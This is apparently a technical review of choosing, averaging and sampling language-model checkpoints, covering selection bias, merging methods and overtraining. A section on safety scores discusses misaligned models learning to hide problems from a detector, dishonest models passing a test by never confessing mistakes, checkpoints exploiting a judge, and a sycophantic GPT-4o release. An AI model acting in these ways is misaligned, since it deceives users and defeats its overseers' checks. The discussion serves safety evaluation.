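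For both tasks in the table, these intervals make it unlikely that the selected checkpoint is even half a point better than the last one on average. They don't show that the last checkpoint is as good as the selected one in every run. In the mathematics experiments, choosing by accuracy gave a better average result than the last checkpoint in nine of the 19 combinations and a worse one in ten.

Validation loss did poorly in the mathematics runs because it favoured the wrong checkpoints, not because of bad luck. It was already fairly stable, since a tenfold increase in data hardly changed the outcome. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as lack of bias, but here the problem was bias. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found a similar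 problem when fine-tuning language models to imitate a stronger model on tasks. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, while the checkpoint with the best task score always came from the third epoch or later.

Chang and colleagues also measured the bias from choosing a checkpoint and evaluating it on the same questions. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it (0.92 to 1.80) but only 0.05 points better on the other half (−0.22 to 0.34), so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

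In runs like these, the last checkpoint is therefore a sensible default, and a developer should have good evidence before choosing another. Getting that evidence can take many test questions. If 12% of answers differ between two checkpoints, as in the earlier example with 60 changed answers out of 500, it takes about 4,800 questions for a one-point gain to reach two standard errors.

The default may not carry over to other kinds of training. All these fine-tuning runs were short and used small datasets, and the learning rate fell steadily to the end, which probably favoured the last checkpoint. The experiments also measured broad accuracy. When a specific ability has dropped by 20 points, a few hundred questions are enough to show that an earlier checkpoint is better at it. Checkpoint agreement could then be a bad guide, because the most common answer may come from the checkpoints that have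 lost the ability.

### Choosing for several abilities

A developer who wants several abilities can combine them into one weighted score. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), which trains a model to locate the evidence of safety failures in conversations, averaged its scores for finding the relevant turns and the relevant words. It selected epoch 8 of 20 on this basis. Equal weights like these don't guarantee equal influence. If one score varies by 20 points between checkpoints and the other by two, the first will nearly always determine which checkpoint is selected.

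Setting a minimum score for each ability prevents a large gain in one from making up for a serious loss in another. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) compared candidate models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but excluded any whose answers failed a quality check. It measured refusal of harmful requests only after the selection, so the choice could not favour models that scored well on the refusal test by chance.

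A checkpoint can also clear a minimum by chance because of measurement error. With a required accuracy of 70% and a standard error of 2 points, a checkpoint whose true accuracy is just under 70% will pass almost half the time. Requiring a measured score of 73.3% reduces this to about 5%, but also rejects some checkpoints that are good enough.

If the developer can't agree on weights or minimums in advance, they can still discard any checkpoint that another one matches or beats on every ability and beats on at least one. In the earlier example with abilities A and B, checkpoint 1 scored 60 and 20 while checkpoint 2 scored 80 and 40, so checkpoint 1 can be discarded. The other four remain, since each gain in B comes with a loss in A. This method becomes less useful as the number of abilities grows. If ten checkpoints' scores on each ability are unrelated to their scores on the others, an average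 of about three checkpoints will remain when there are two abilities, five when there are three, and eight when there are five.

Paritok-4B shows how little scores may help in choosing which checkpoint to release. *Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) describes a model that shortens files and program output before a coding agent reads them. The model learned by imitating a larger "teacher" model, which removed some segments entirely and shortened others. Shi and Chen tested the last five checkpoints on 100 segments from code repositories not in the training data.

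| Step | Keep-or-remove decisions matching the teacher | Share of the teacher's removals found | Share of tokens left (lower is better) | Similarity to the teacher's text | Share of identifiers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.233 | 30.1 | 0.399 |
| 2,000 (released) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.236 | 34.2 | 0.383 |
| 2,200 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.221 | 33.2 | 0.393 |
| 2,400 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.231 | 34.4 | 0.380 |
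| 2,538 (last) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 34.8 | 0.382 |

None of the five checkpoints in the table matches or beats another on every measure, so none can be discarded as inferior. Shi and Chen judged step 2,200 marginally best overall but released step 2,000, which was the only checkpoint to pass all four of their tests on real workloads and showed no structural fault. The last checkpoint wrote text closest to the teacher's, but on one workload it shortened the most protected kind of text more than the second most protected kind, reversing the intended order.

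Their decision is reasonable, because the scores were too close to separate the checkpoints. With 100 segments, the standard error of the first measure is about 5 points, and the checkpoints' scores span only 3. But the other evidence is also weak. A checkpoint that handles 80% of such workloads correctly will pass all four tests 41% of the time. The fault in the last checkpoint may also have come from the training data, where the teacher had shortened the most protected text slightly more than the next most protected kind. Shi and Chen later evaluated the released checkpoint on 300 software problems, but they did not run the same test on step 2,200, so it is still unknown which checkpoint was better in use.

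OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its evaluations and a small user trial gave good results, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The launch tests did not measure sycophancy, so reweighting the existing scores could not have revealed the problem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

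### Choosing by a safety score

Selection bias is more serious when the score comes from a safety test, because a lucky pass can lead to the release of a harmful model. Suppose each harmful checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing, independent of the others. If a developer tests up to ten harmful checkpoints and keeps the first that passes, the chance of keeping a harmful model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

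A checkpoint that fails should still be rejected. The AI Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares rejecting models that fail a test with training them to pass it. In its example, 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, roughly one with the goals its developers intended. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time. Of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Of the 820 that fail, ten are aligned, or about 1%.

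If the developer adds the test to the training objective instead, the chance of alignment would stay near 10%, according to the post. This assumes that a small change to the parameters is enough to make a misaligned model pass, so training would mostly teach such models to hide the problem. Rejection removes the models that fail without changing the others. Its benefit depends on how much more likely aligned models are to pass the test. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%.

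A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the candidates are not independent. Different training attempts share data, methods and often the same developers, so each failure should lower confidence in the rest. The objection is even stronger for checkpoints from one run. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a set of test results:

odds that the model is safe = odds before testing × P(results if safe) / P(results if harmful)

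Suppose a run is equally likely to have produced only safe checkpoints or only harmful ones. Safe checkpoints pass a safety test 90% of the time and harmful ones 10%, with independent errors. After a single pass, the odds that the model is safe are 0.9 / 0.1, or a 90% chance. If two checkpoints fail before a third passes, the odds are (0.1² × 0.9) / (0.9² × 0.1), or 1 to 9, which is a 10% chance. A developer who reports only the pass therefore makes the model look safer than the full results suggest.

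A model's safety can also change during a run, in which case earlier failures count for less. But the developer needs evidence of a real change, such as passes at several neighbouring checkpoints or a known change in training. Rejecting checkpoints that fail can do harm if misaligned models are more likely to pass than aligned ones. The reply suggests this could happen with a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes, since a dishonest model could pass by never admitting any.

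A developer needs a final safety test that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. New questions alone may not be enough, so the test should also use a different method of judging, such as human reviewers. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, chose checkpoints with questions that appeared in neither the training data nor the final benchmarks, but the same model judged answers during both training and selection. The new questions protect against memorisation, but a checkpoint that has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could still score well.

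The final test loses its value if developers keep reusing it. If a harmful model has a 5% chance of passing, three independent attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to 14%. Adjusting the model in response to each result can make the test even less reliable. For k models and n test questions, Mania and colleagues give a typical error of about √(log k / n) when developers choose the models without looking at the results, and up to √(k / n) when they use earlier results to choose later models. With 100 models, the second figure is nearly five times the first.

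Mania and colleagues cite tests on newly collected images that found little or no overfitting in image classification after years of reusing the same test sets. Reusing safety tests is riskier, because they may have far fewer questions and releasing the wrong checkpoint even once can do serious harm. If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test, the developer should reject it, count the failure as evidence against the rest of the run, and use a fresh test for the next candidate.

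## What does averaging checkpoints do to an ability that comes and goes?

A developer can combine several checkpoints from the same run instead of choosing one. Checkpoint averaging takes the mean of each parameter across the checkpoints, which gives one model that is the same size and runs just as fast as any of them. This takes very little compute compared with training, but the averaged model may lack an ability that some of the checkpoints had.

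### How to weight the checkpoints

Number the checkpoints θ₁ to θ_K from oldest to newest, and give checkpoint i a weight cᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. The averaged model is

θ̄ = Σᵢ cᵢθᵢ

A uniform average sets every weight to 1 / K. An exponential average favours recent checkpoints by updating a running average each time a new one arrives:

new average = γ × new checkpoint + (1 − γ) × old average

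A third kind of average imitates learning-rate decay. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, describe a method called Warmup-Stable-Merge, which keeps the learning rate constant and merges checkpoints in place of a decay. It relies on the fact that any weighted average equals the oldest checkpoint plus scaled-down versions of the later changes:

θ̄ = θ₁ + Σⱼ Wⱼ(θⱼ₊₁ − θⱼ), where Wⱼ = cⱼ₊₁ + … + c_K

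The factor Wⱼ has roughly the same effect on that stretch of training as a lower learning rate would have had. To imitate a decay that multiplies the learning rate by D(s) after a fraction s of the window, the developer sets Wⱼ = D(j / K) and calculates the averaging weights from these values. The oldest checkpoint gets 1 − W₁, the newest gets W_K₋₁, and each checkpoint i in between gets Wᵢ₋₁ − Wᵢ.

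The table gives the resulting weights for five checkpoints, in percent.

| Average | Oldest | Second | Third | Fourth | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Imitating a linear decay, 1 − s | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Imitating a square-root decay, 1 − √s | 44.7 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
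| QAM, linear decay | 3.8 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 3.8 |

Averaging checkpoints to imitate a linear learning-rate decay means weighting them equally. A square-root decay falls quickly at first, so it shrinks most of the later changes and leaves the average close to the oldest checkpoint. However, the name "1 − √" can refer to different weights. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses it for weights that favour the newest checkpoints, and in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) the oldest checkpoint gets no weight. Reproducing a recipe therefore requires knowing its exact weights.

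Averaging also imitates learning-rate decay imperfectly, because the recorded changes come from training at the full learning rate. A real decay would have taken the model through different parameters and so produced different updates. The QAM weights in the last row correct for this. Wang and colleagues prove that these weights exactly reproduce a real decay when the loss is quadratic and the optimiser is plain gradient descent. Language model training meets neither condition, so in practice the weights are a well-motivated guess.

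### What an average does to a score

Let S(θ) be a model's score on some test, and let δᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ be checkpoint i's deviation from the average. If the deviations are small, the score is approximately linear near the average:

S(θᵢ) ≈ S(θ̄) + δᵢ · ∇S(θ̄)

The weighted deviations add up to zero, so taking the weighted average of both sides removes the last term and leaves

S(θ̄) ≈ Σᵢ cᵢS(θᵢ)

To first order, the averaged model's score is the mean of its members' scores. Nishida and colleagues use this argument to explain why averaging should make scores steadier, but it is not a reason to expect better scores.

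The possible gain comes from curvature. For a loss L, keeping one more term gives

L(θᵢ) ≈ L(θ̄) + δᵢ · ∇L(θ̄) + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the average, and δᵢᵀHδᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of that deviation. Averaging both sides again gives

L(θ̄) ≈ Σᵢ cᵢL(θᵢ) − ½ Σᵢ cᵢδᵢᵀHδᵢ

The averaged model's loss is the mean loss of its members minus half their average curvature. For example, if a model has one parameter, x, and its loss is x², checkpoints at 1 and −1 each have a loss of 1, while their average, at 0, has a loss of 0.

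Real checkpoints can behave like this. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured validation loss along the straight line between neighbouring checkpoints of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Loss was clearly lower at the midpoint than at either end. Between consecutive averages of eight checkpoints, it fell steadily from the earlier average to the later one. They picture training as a descent along a valley, with the model bouncing between the steep sides as it goes. Averaging cancels much of the bouncing and keeps the progress along the valley floor.

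These approximations predict different effects on the different kinds of change. A uniform average of K checkpoints cuts independent noise by a factor of about √K, just as averaging their scores does. The curve of averaged scores will look even smoother than that, because consecutive averages share all but one of their members. When the window moves forward, the newest checkpoint enters, the oldest leaves, and the average changes by

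(S_new − S_old) / K

The typical step between neighbouring scores therefore shrinks by a factor of K, not √K. Averaging would produce much of this smoothness however the model behaved, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that an ability has become stable.

Averaging checkpoints makes the peak of a slow rise and fall lower and later. If an ability scores 50, 60, 70, 80, 70, 60 and 50 at successive checkpoints, a uniform average of the last five checkpoints reaches its highest score, 68, two checkpoints after the real peak. In general, averaging the last K checkpoints delays the peak by (K − 1) / 2 intervals. To first order, smoothing the scores distorts the graph in the same way, but averaging checkpoints also changes the model itself.

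Averaging dilutes an ability most when only one checkpoint has it. If the newest of five checkpoints scores 80% and the others score zero, the predicted score is 16% for a uniform average, 40% for the exponential average in the table and about 8% for the average that imitates a square-root decay.

### Where the approximations fail

The first-order argument works better for log-odds, which can change gradually, than for accuracy, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the correct one are 1.5 at one checkpoint and −1.5 at the other four. If log-odds average linearly, the merged model's log-odds are −0.9, which gives the correct answer a probability of 29%. The merged model therefore gets every question wrong, although the five checkpoints average 20% accuracy. If four checkpoints have log-odds of 1.5 and one has −1.5,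 the merged model's log-odds are 0.9 and it gets every question right.

In this case, averaging acts like a vote weighted by confidence. A single checkpoint with log-odds of 10 would outweigh four at −1.5. So a transient ability can survive in the average if the checkpoints that have it are much more confident than the rest.

Both approximations also assume that the checkpoints are close together. Wang and colleagues merged the same checkpoints from two open models with QAM and with Warmup-Stable-Merge. Over short windows, the two methods' scores differed by a median of about 0.35 points. But when the researchers merged 40 checkpoints of the 9-billion-parameter OpenEuroLLM Prelude, covering 1.56 trillion tokens, the Warmup-Stable-Merge models scored 33 to 36 points lower in mathematics than QAM. One of these models was a uniform average. Part of the gap came from a failure to generate text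 properly, which neither approximation would predict from the scores of the individual checkpoints.

The curvature of the training loss is also a poor guide to how averaging affects a particular ability. Training pushes the loss down, so the loss is likely to curve upwards around the path the model takes. Performance on a narrow task may not follow this pattern. If two checkpoints solve a task with different circuits, averaging their weights may break both circuits, even though it lowers the overall loss.

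Averaging can even raise the overall loss when older members hold the model back. In *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) mixed the final checkpoint with a uniform average of recent ones:

(1 − α) × final checkpoint + α × average

Ousherovitch and Wang trained a small 12-layer language model five times, decaying the learning rate to 5% of its peak. Of the settings they tried, α = 0.4 gave the best validation loss, about 0.0008 bits per byte better than the final checkpoint, while the full average (α = 1) was 0.0007 worse. When they decayed the learning rate only to 15%, the final checkpoint became worse and the partly averaged model became better. A higher learning rate leaves more noise for averaging to remove, so it makes sense to choose the decay and the average together.

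### Tests on scores that fluctuate

Nishida and colleagues averaged the most recent 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints of their 13-billion-parameter model. Over the last fifth of training, single checkpoints had a mean overall score of 47.7%. Averaging raised the mean and reduced the spread, and averaging more checkpoints generally had a larger effect. Most task categories showed the same pattern. Answers to individual questions also switched less often between right and wrong.

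The mean score should have fallen slightly under the first-order argument, because scores were still improving and the averaged model includes older checkpoints. It rose instead, probably because of curvature. However, the scores cover broad categories of task, so a small rise in their mean can't show whether a rare ability survived.

They also tried keeping the checkpoints separate and taking a majority vote on each question. Voting gave steadier answers to individual questions, while averaging the parameters tended to give better mean scores. Voting over 20 checkpoints requires running 20 models for every question. They could also use it only on questions with a few fixed answer options.

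Wen and colleagues tested averaging on a harder case, mode-hopping. They merged sets of five consecutive checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and ran the successive-answers test, in which the model can either do the arithmetic or continue the pattern. They chose checkpoints from along the oscillating curve because they expected merging nearly identical ones to achieve little. The swings became smaller but didn't disappear.

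The majority-vote picture suggests why. If a model solves the task at a share p of its checkpoints, independently, then the chance that at least three of five members solve it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose each checkpoint has the ability independently with probability p, and the average of five checkpoints has it when at least three of them do. The averaged model then has the ability 99% of the time when p is 0.9, 84% when p is 0.7 and only 16% when p is 0.3. Averaging would therefore make a common ability more dependable and a rare one rarer. Bad checkpoints would do more damage than this calculation implies if they came in clusters, because all five checkpoints could fall within one cluster.

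Wen and colleagues conclude that averaging can't fix mode-hopping. Their result supports this for five checkpoints and one family of tests, but a wider window might do better when most of the checkpoints in it solve the task. A useful next experiment would be to merge only the checkpoints that pass the test, then measure the merged model on new questions to allow for selection bias.

### When averaging moves the best stopping point

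The best single checkpoint may be the wrong place to stop training if a developer plans to average checkpoints. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Post-Hoc Reversal* using three changes that a developer can make after training: averaging checkpoints, combining the predictions of several runs (an ensemble), and temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence without changing its chosen answers.

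Let M be an error measure, where lower is better, and let T be one of these changes. Two sets of models, a₁ to a_K and b₁ to b_K, show post-hoc reversal if

M(aₖ) ≥ M(bₖ) for every k, but M(T(a₁, …, a_K)) < M(T(b₁, …, b_K))

No model in the first set is better than its counterpart in the second, yet the first set gives a better result after the change.

In the clearest example, Ranjan and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 photographs labeled by human annotators. In the noisiest version, about 40% of the labels were wrong. At each epoch, they averaged all the checkpoints up to that point. The error of a single checkpoint was lowest near epoch 5, while an ensemble of eight averaged models, one from each of eight runs, was best near epoch 60. Part of that shift came from combining runs, but even within a single run, the averaged model improved between epochs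 5 and 50 while individual checkpoints got worse.

The table shows the test error for one run, in percent. The third column gives the error after averaging the checkpoints up to the epoch where a single checkpoint had the best validation score. The fourth gives the error after averaging up to the epoch where the average itself had the best validation score.

| Data | Single checkpoint | Average, stopping by single score | Average, stopping by averaged score |
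|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean labels | 9.75 | 9.09 | 9.10 |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong | 28.63 | 27.13 | 24.84 |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong | 46.84 | 46.12 | 44.14 |
| Satellite images of land use | 43.20 | 42.69 | 39.92 |

The choice of stopping point made no real difference with clean labels. With 40% wrong labels, averaging reduced the error by 0.7 points under the usual stopping rule and by 2.7 points when the stopping point was based on the averaged model. The test labels had the same kind of mistakes, so even a perfect classifier would have an error of about 40% in that setting.

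Ranjan and colleagues attribute the reversal to mislabelled examples. A network keeps learning useful patterns from the correct labels while it memorises the wrong ones, and in a single checkpoint the harm from memorising eventually outweighs the useful learning. Predictions on mislabelled training images flipped between epochs about twice as often as predictions on correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of this fluctuation while preserving what is stable across checkpoints. Consistent with this, the averaged model fitted the correctly labelled training images better than a single checkpoint did, and the mislabelled ones worse.

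The same process could work against a useful ability, because averaging would tend to suppress a correct solution that appears at only a few checkpoints, just as it would a memorised mistake.

Their practical advice is to monitor the averaged model during training and use its validation score for early stopping. This needs only one extra copy of the parameters, which the developer updates after epoch t by

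θ̄ₜ = θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (θₜ − θ̄ₜ₋₁) / t

The averaged curve is also smoother, so a patience rule is less likely to end the run because of a noisy dip. But a developer concerned about a transient ability should still test some single checkpoints, because the average may hide both the ability's appearance and its loss.

Some evidence suggests that the advice applies to language models. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on chat conversations and saw a reversal on MMLU between the second and third epochs. Choosing when to stop by the transformed model's score improved MMLU more than 1.5 times as much as the usual procedure did, though this result combined averaging, temperature scaling and an ensemble of eight runs. The fine-tuning also made several passes over a small dataset. Most pre-training goes through most of its data only once or a few times, so the model has less opportunity to memorise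 wrong answers.

### Merging in current pre-training

Developers now merge checkpoints to release a better final model and to estimate, partway through a run, how good the model would be after learning-rate decay. The simplest method is Pre-trained Model Averaging, a uniform average of late checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues compared it with exponential averages on GPT-2 Small, using eight checkpoints 500 steps apart, and found that the uniform average had the lowest and steadiest validation loss. *MergeMix* (2026) also describes a uniform average of the top 16 checkpoints for its final model.

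Merges usually score higher than a typical member. In tests by Wang and colleagues, QAM merges scored higher than the mean of their members in 105 of 108 comparisons across broad groups of tasks. On individual tasks, they scored higher than the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons, but higher than the best member for that task in only 147 and lower in 118. A developer who cares about one ability may therefore do better with a single checkpoint, if there is enough test data to identify it.

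The gain also depends on how far the learning rate has already fallen. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 25-trillion-token run in which NVIDIA compared each checkpoint with the best of three merges. The merges' advantage narrowed as the learning rate decayed, and merges spanning 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens were no better than checkpoints that had gone through the decay. Taking the best of three also slightly favors the merges by chance. NVIDIA still chose a merge spanning 500 billion tokens as its final base model.

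For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built many merges with windows of 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens and chose one that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code well. Choosing among merges is a form of checkpoint selection, so it has the same selection bias. The merged model also has to be tested, even if the individual checkpoints had good results.

SK Telecom used a much narrower window for A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters. It merged the last six checkpoints, which were 25 training steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, apart. The company says this consistently gave a stronger model than any single checkpoint in the window, but its account of the merge includes no scores. The six checkpoints span only about 8 billion tokens, whereas the checkpoints on either side of OLMo 3's arithmetic collapse were 40 billion tokens apart. If A.X K2 changed modes at a similar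 pace, all six checkpoints could easily have been in the same mode. A merge like this can reduce short-term jitter without correcting a longer loss of ability.

The most detailed negative result comes from Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They evaluated 22 merges of a 30-billion-parameter model and compared them with the checkpoint they had already selected. The best was a uniform average of 13 late checkpoints:

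| Measure | Selected checkpoint | Best merge |
|---|---|---|
| German bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.3656 | 0.3637 |
| German accuracy | 80.10% | 80.34% |
| English bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.4390 | 0.4396 |
| English accuracy | 77.39% | 77.28% |

German improved slightly and English became slightly worse, so Droste and colleagues kept the single checkpoint. The small German gain may not be due to merging, because the 13 checkpoints came from a later stage with about 0.3 trillion more tokens of training, and the table shows the best of 22 attempts. The learning rate had already fallen to a hundredth of its peak before that stage, which probably left little noise to remove. In A.X K2's last stage, by comparison, the learning rate was still a tenth of its peak.

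Adding more checkpoints from the same run eventually stops helping, because averaging can't remove an error that all of them share. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, express this for a loss that is approximately quadratic:

expected excess loss = bias + V_within / K_eff + V_between

V_within is the contribution from fluctuations along a run, and K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints, which is usually smaller than the actual number. V_between is the contribution from differences that persist throughout a run, such as those due to data order or learning rate. One way to try to reduce V_between is to start several branches from one checkpoint, average the best checkpoints within each branch, and then average the branches. With the same total training budget, this beat the best average from a single run. It may also help with a transient ability if the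 branches lose it at different times, but an ability they all lose in the same way would still be missing.

### Drawing answers from several checkpoints

Temporal sampling avoids dilution by keeping the checkpoints separate. Li and colleagues proposed it after finding that models lose the ability to solve some problems during post-training. The method takes the t most recent checkpoints and divides k attempts at a problem among them in rotation. With 64 attempts and eight checkpoints, each checkpoint makes eight.

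Li and colleagues measure the chance that at least one of these attempts is correct. If checkpoint j solves problem i with probability rᵢⱼ and makes kⱼ attempts, then

Pass@k|t = average over problems i of [1 − Πⱼ(1 − rᵢⱼ)^kⱼ]

The product is the probability that every attempt fails. With t = 1, this is the usual Pass@k score for the final checkpoint.

Suppose, for example, that the final checkpoint solves problem A 20% of the time and never solves problem B, while an earlier checkpoint does the reverse. Eight attempts by the final checkpoint have an 83% chance of solving A and no chance of solving B, for an average of 42%. Four attempts by each checkpoint have a 59% chance of solving each problem. Splitting the attempts lowers the chance of solving A, where extra attempts were becoming less useful, but raises the chance of solving B by much more.

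To estimate the score, Li and colleagues generated N = 64 answers per problem from each checkpoint and counted the correct ones, Cᵢⱼ. They then replaced (1 − rᵢⱼ)^kⱼ with the chance that kⱼ answers drawn from the 64 without replacement would all be wrong:

C(N − Cᵢⱼ, kⱼ) / C(N, kⱼ)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is an unbiased estimate.

With eight checkpoints and 64 attempts, the method raised pass@k for Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning. The gain was more than 19 points on problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, 13 on a set from the AMC, an easier competition, and 4 on the 2025 AIME. On the 2024 AIME, five attempts spread over the checkpoints matched 64 attempts by the final checkpoint. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems and 4 points is about one.

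Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. This is realistic for a computer-checked proof or a program with good tests, but not for most questions. When the answer was chosen by majority vote among the 64 answers, the gains were about 8 points on the 2024 AIME and 7 on each of the other two sets. When a separate reward model chose the answer, the gains were 7 and 1 points on the two AIME sets and 8 on the AMC. Voting helps least with the rarest abilities, because if only one checkpoint in five can solve a problem, its correct answers may be outvoted, whereas a reliable checker would find them.

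Keeping several checkpoints takes a modest amount of storage. At two bytes per parameter, eight checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 112 gigabytes. Li and colleagues also tested LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small correction to it, so each checkpoint needs to store only its corrections. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA correction of rank 16 has less than 1% as many parameters as the full matrix. After supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, sampling from eight checkpoints still did better on the AIME than sampling from the last one.

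Serving the models is more awkward. Li and colleagues compare methods with the same number of attempts, but using eight models takes more memory and computation than making the same number of attempts with one. A server must hold all eight in memory or keep swapping them, and each must process the prompt separately, while a single model can process it once and reuse the result for all 64 answers. The repeated processing matters little when the answers are much longer than the prompt, but it can add a lot of computation for short answers to long documents. A service that gives each user only one answer would gain nothing from the extra checkpoints without a way to choose the right one for each question.

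## Which checkpoint is the best starting point for further training?

Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model before anyone uses it, so the checkpoint they want is the one that will score best after that training. Suppose A is the planned training procedure, B is its fixed budget (such as a number of steps on a given dataset), and S is the score on the tests that matter. The value of checkpoint θₜ as a starting point is then

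V(t) = E[S(A_B(θₜ))]

where E is the average over chance differences between fine-tuning runs, such as the order of the data. V(t) equals the checkpoint's present score plus whatever it gains or loses in the further training. A checkpoint that scores 60 and gains 5 points is therefore a worse choice than one that scores 58 and gains 9. The score has to cover old abilities as well as new ones, since fine-tuning often damages what a model could already do.

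*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually pick the best model at the end of each training stage and pass it to the next. This can miss the best final model, which may come from a checkpoint that ranked second at an earlier stage.

### Overtraining

A base model can keep improving while the fine-tuned model made from it gets worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of three open models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B, using two datasets for instruction following and one for answering questions about images. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the model that did best on the fine-tuning task.

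The decline was clearest in OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on instruction-following conversations, it did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it was only as good as a checkpoint with half as much pre-training. When models were fine-tuned on the image data, longer pre-training kept improving their answers about images but led to worse scores on some text benchmarks.

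Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. These models may not have trained for long enough. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. It is not known whether this ratio determines when the decline begins.

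To look for a cause, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the models' parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. At first, longer training gave a better model even after the noise, because the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Eventually the damage outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

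Springer and colleagues also prove that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But it also gives the noise something new to disrupt, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. The loss after noise therefore changes by

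σ(2dγ² − σ)

If 2dγ² is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss under noise by 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Late in training, only weak features are left to learn, so continuing to train raises this loss.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task. Even with the learning rate tuned separately for each checkpoint, very long pre-training of the small models led to worse results on the new task for two of the six datasets, and to worse prediction of ordinary web text for four.

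### The role of learning-rate decay

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the falling rate explains much of the effect. Its explanation depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Near a minimum, moving the parameters a distance δ in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hδ², so the same move in the steepest direction raises the loss twice as much when the model is twice as sharp.

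Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η is unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of the sharpest regions, which it can enter once the rate falls. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in five language models by adding noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had a constant learning rate for most of pre-training. Their sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to decay, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

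This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and most of it comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the loss of old abilities but did not compare how well the fine-tuned models handled new examples of the fine-tuning task, so a sharper checkpoint could still be the better choice for someone who cares only about that task.

The small models in the overtraining study are evidence that learning-rate decay isn't the only cause, since the learning rate had decayed to zero in all of them and those with more training were still more sensitive. But a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at a low learning rate, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of decay from the effect of more training.

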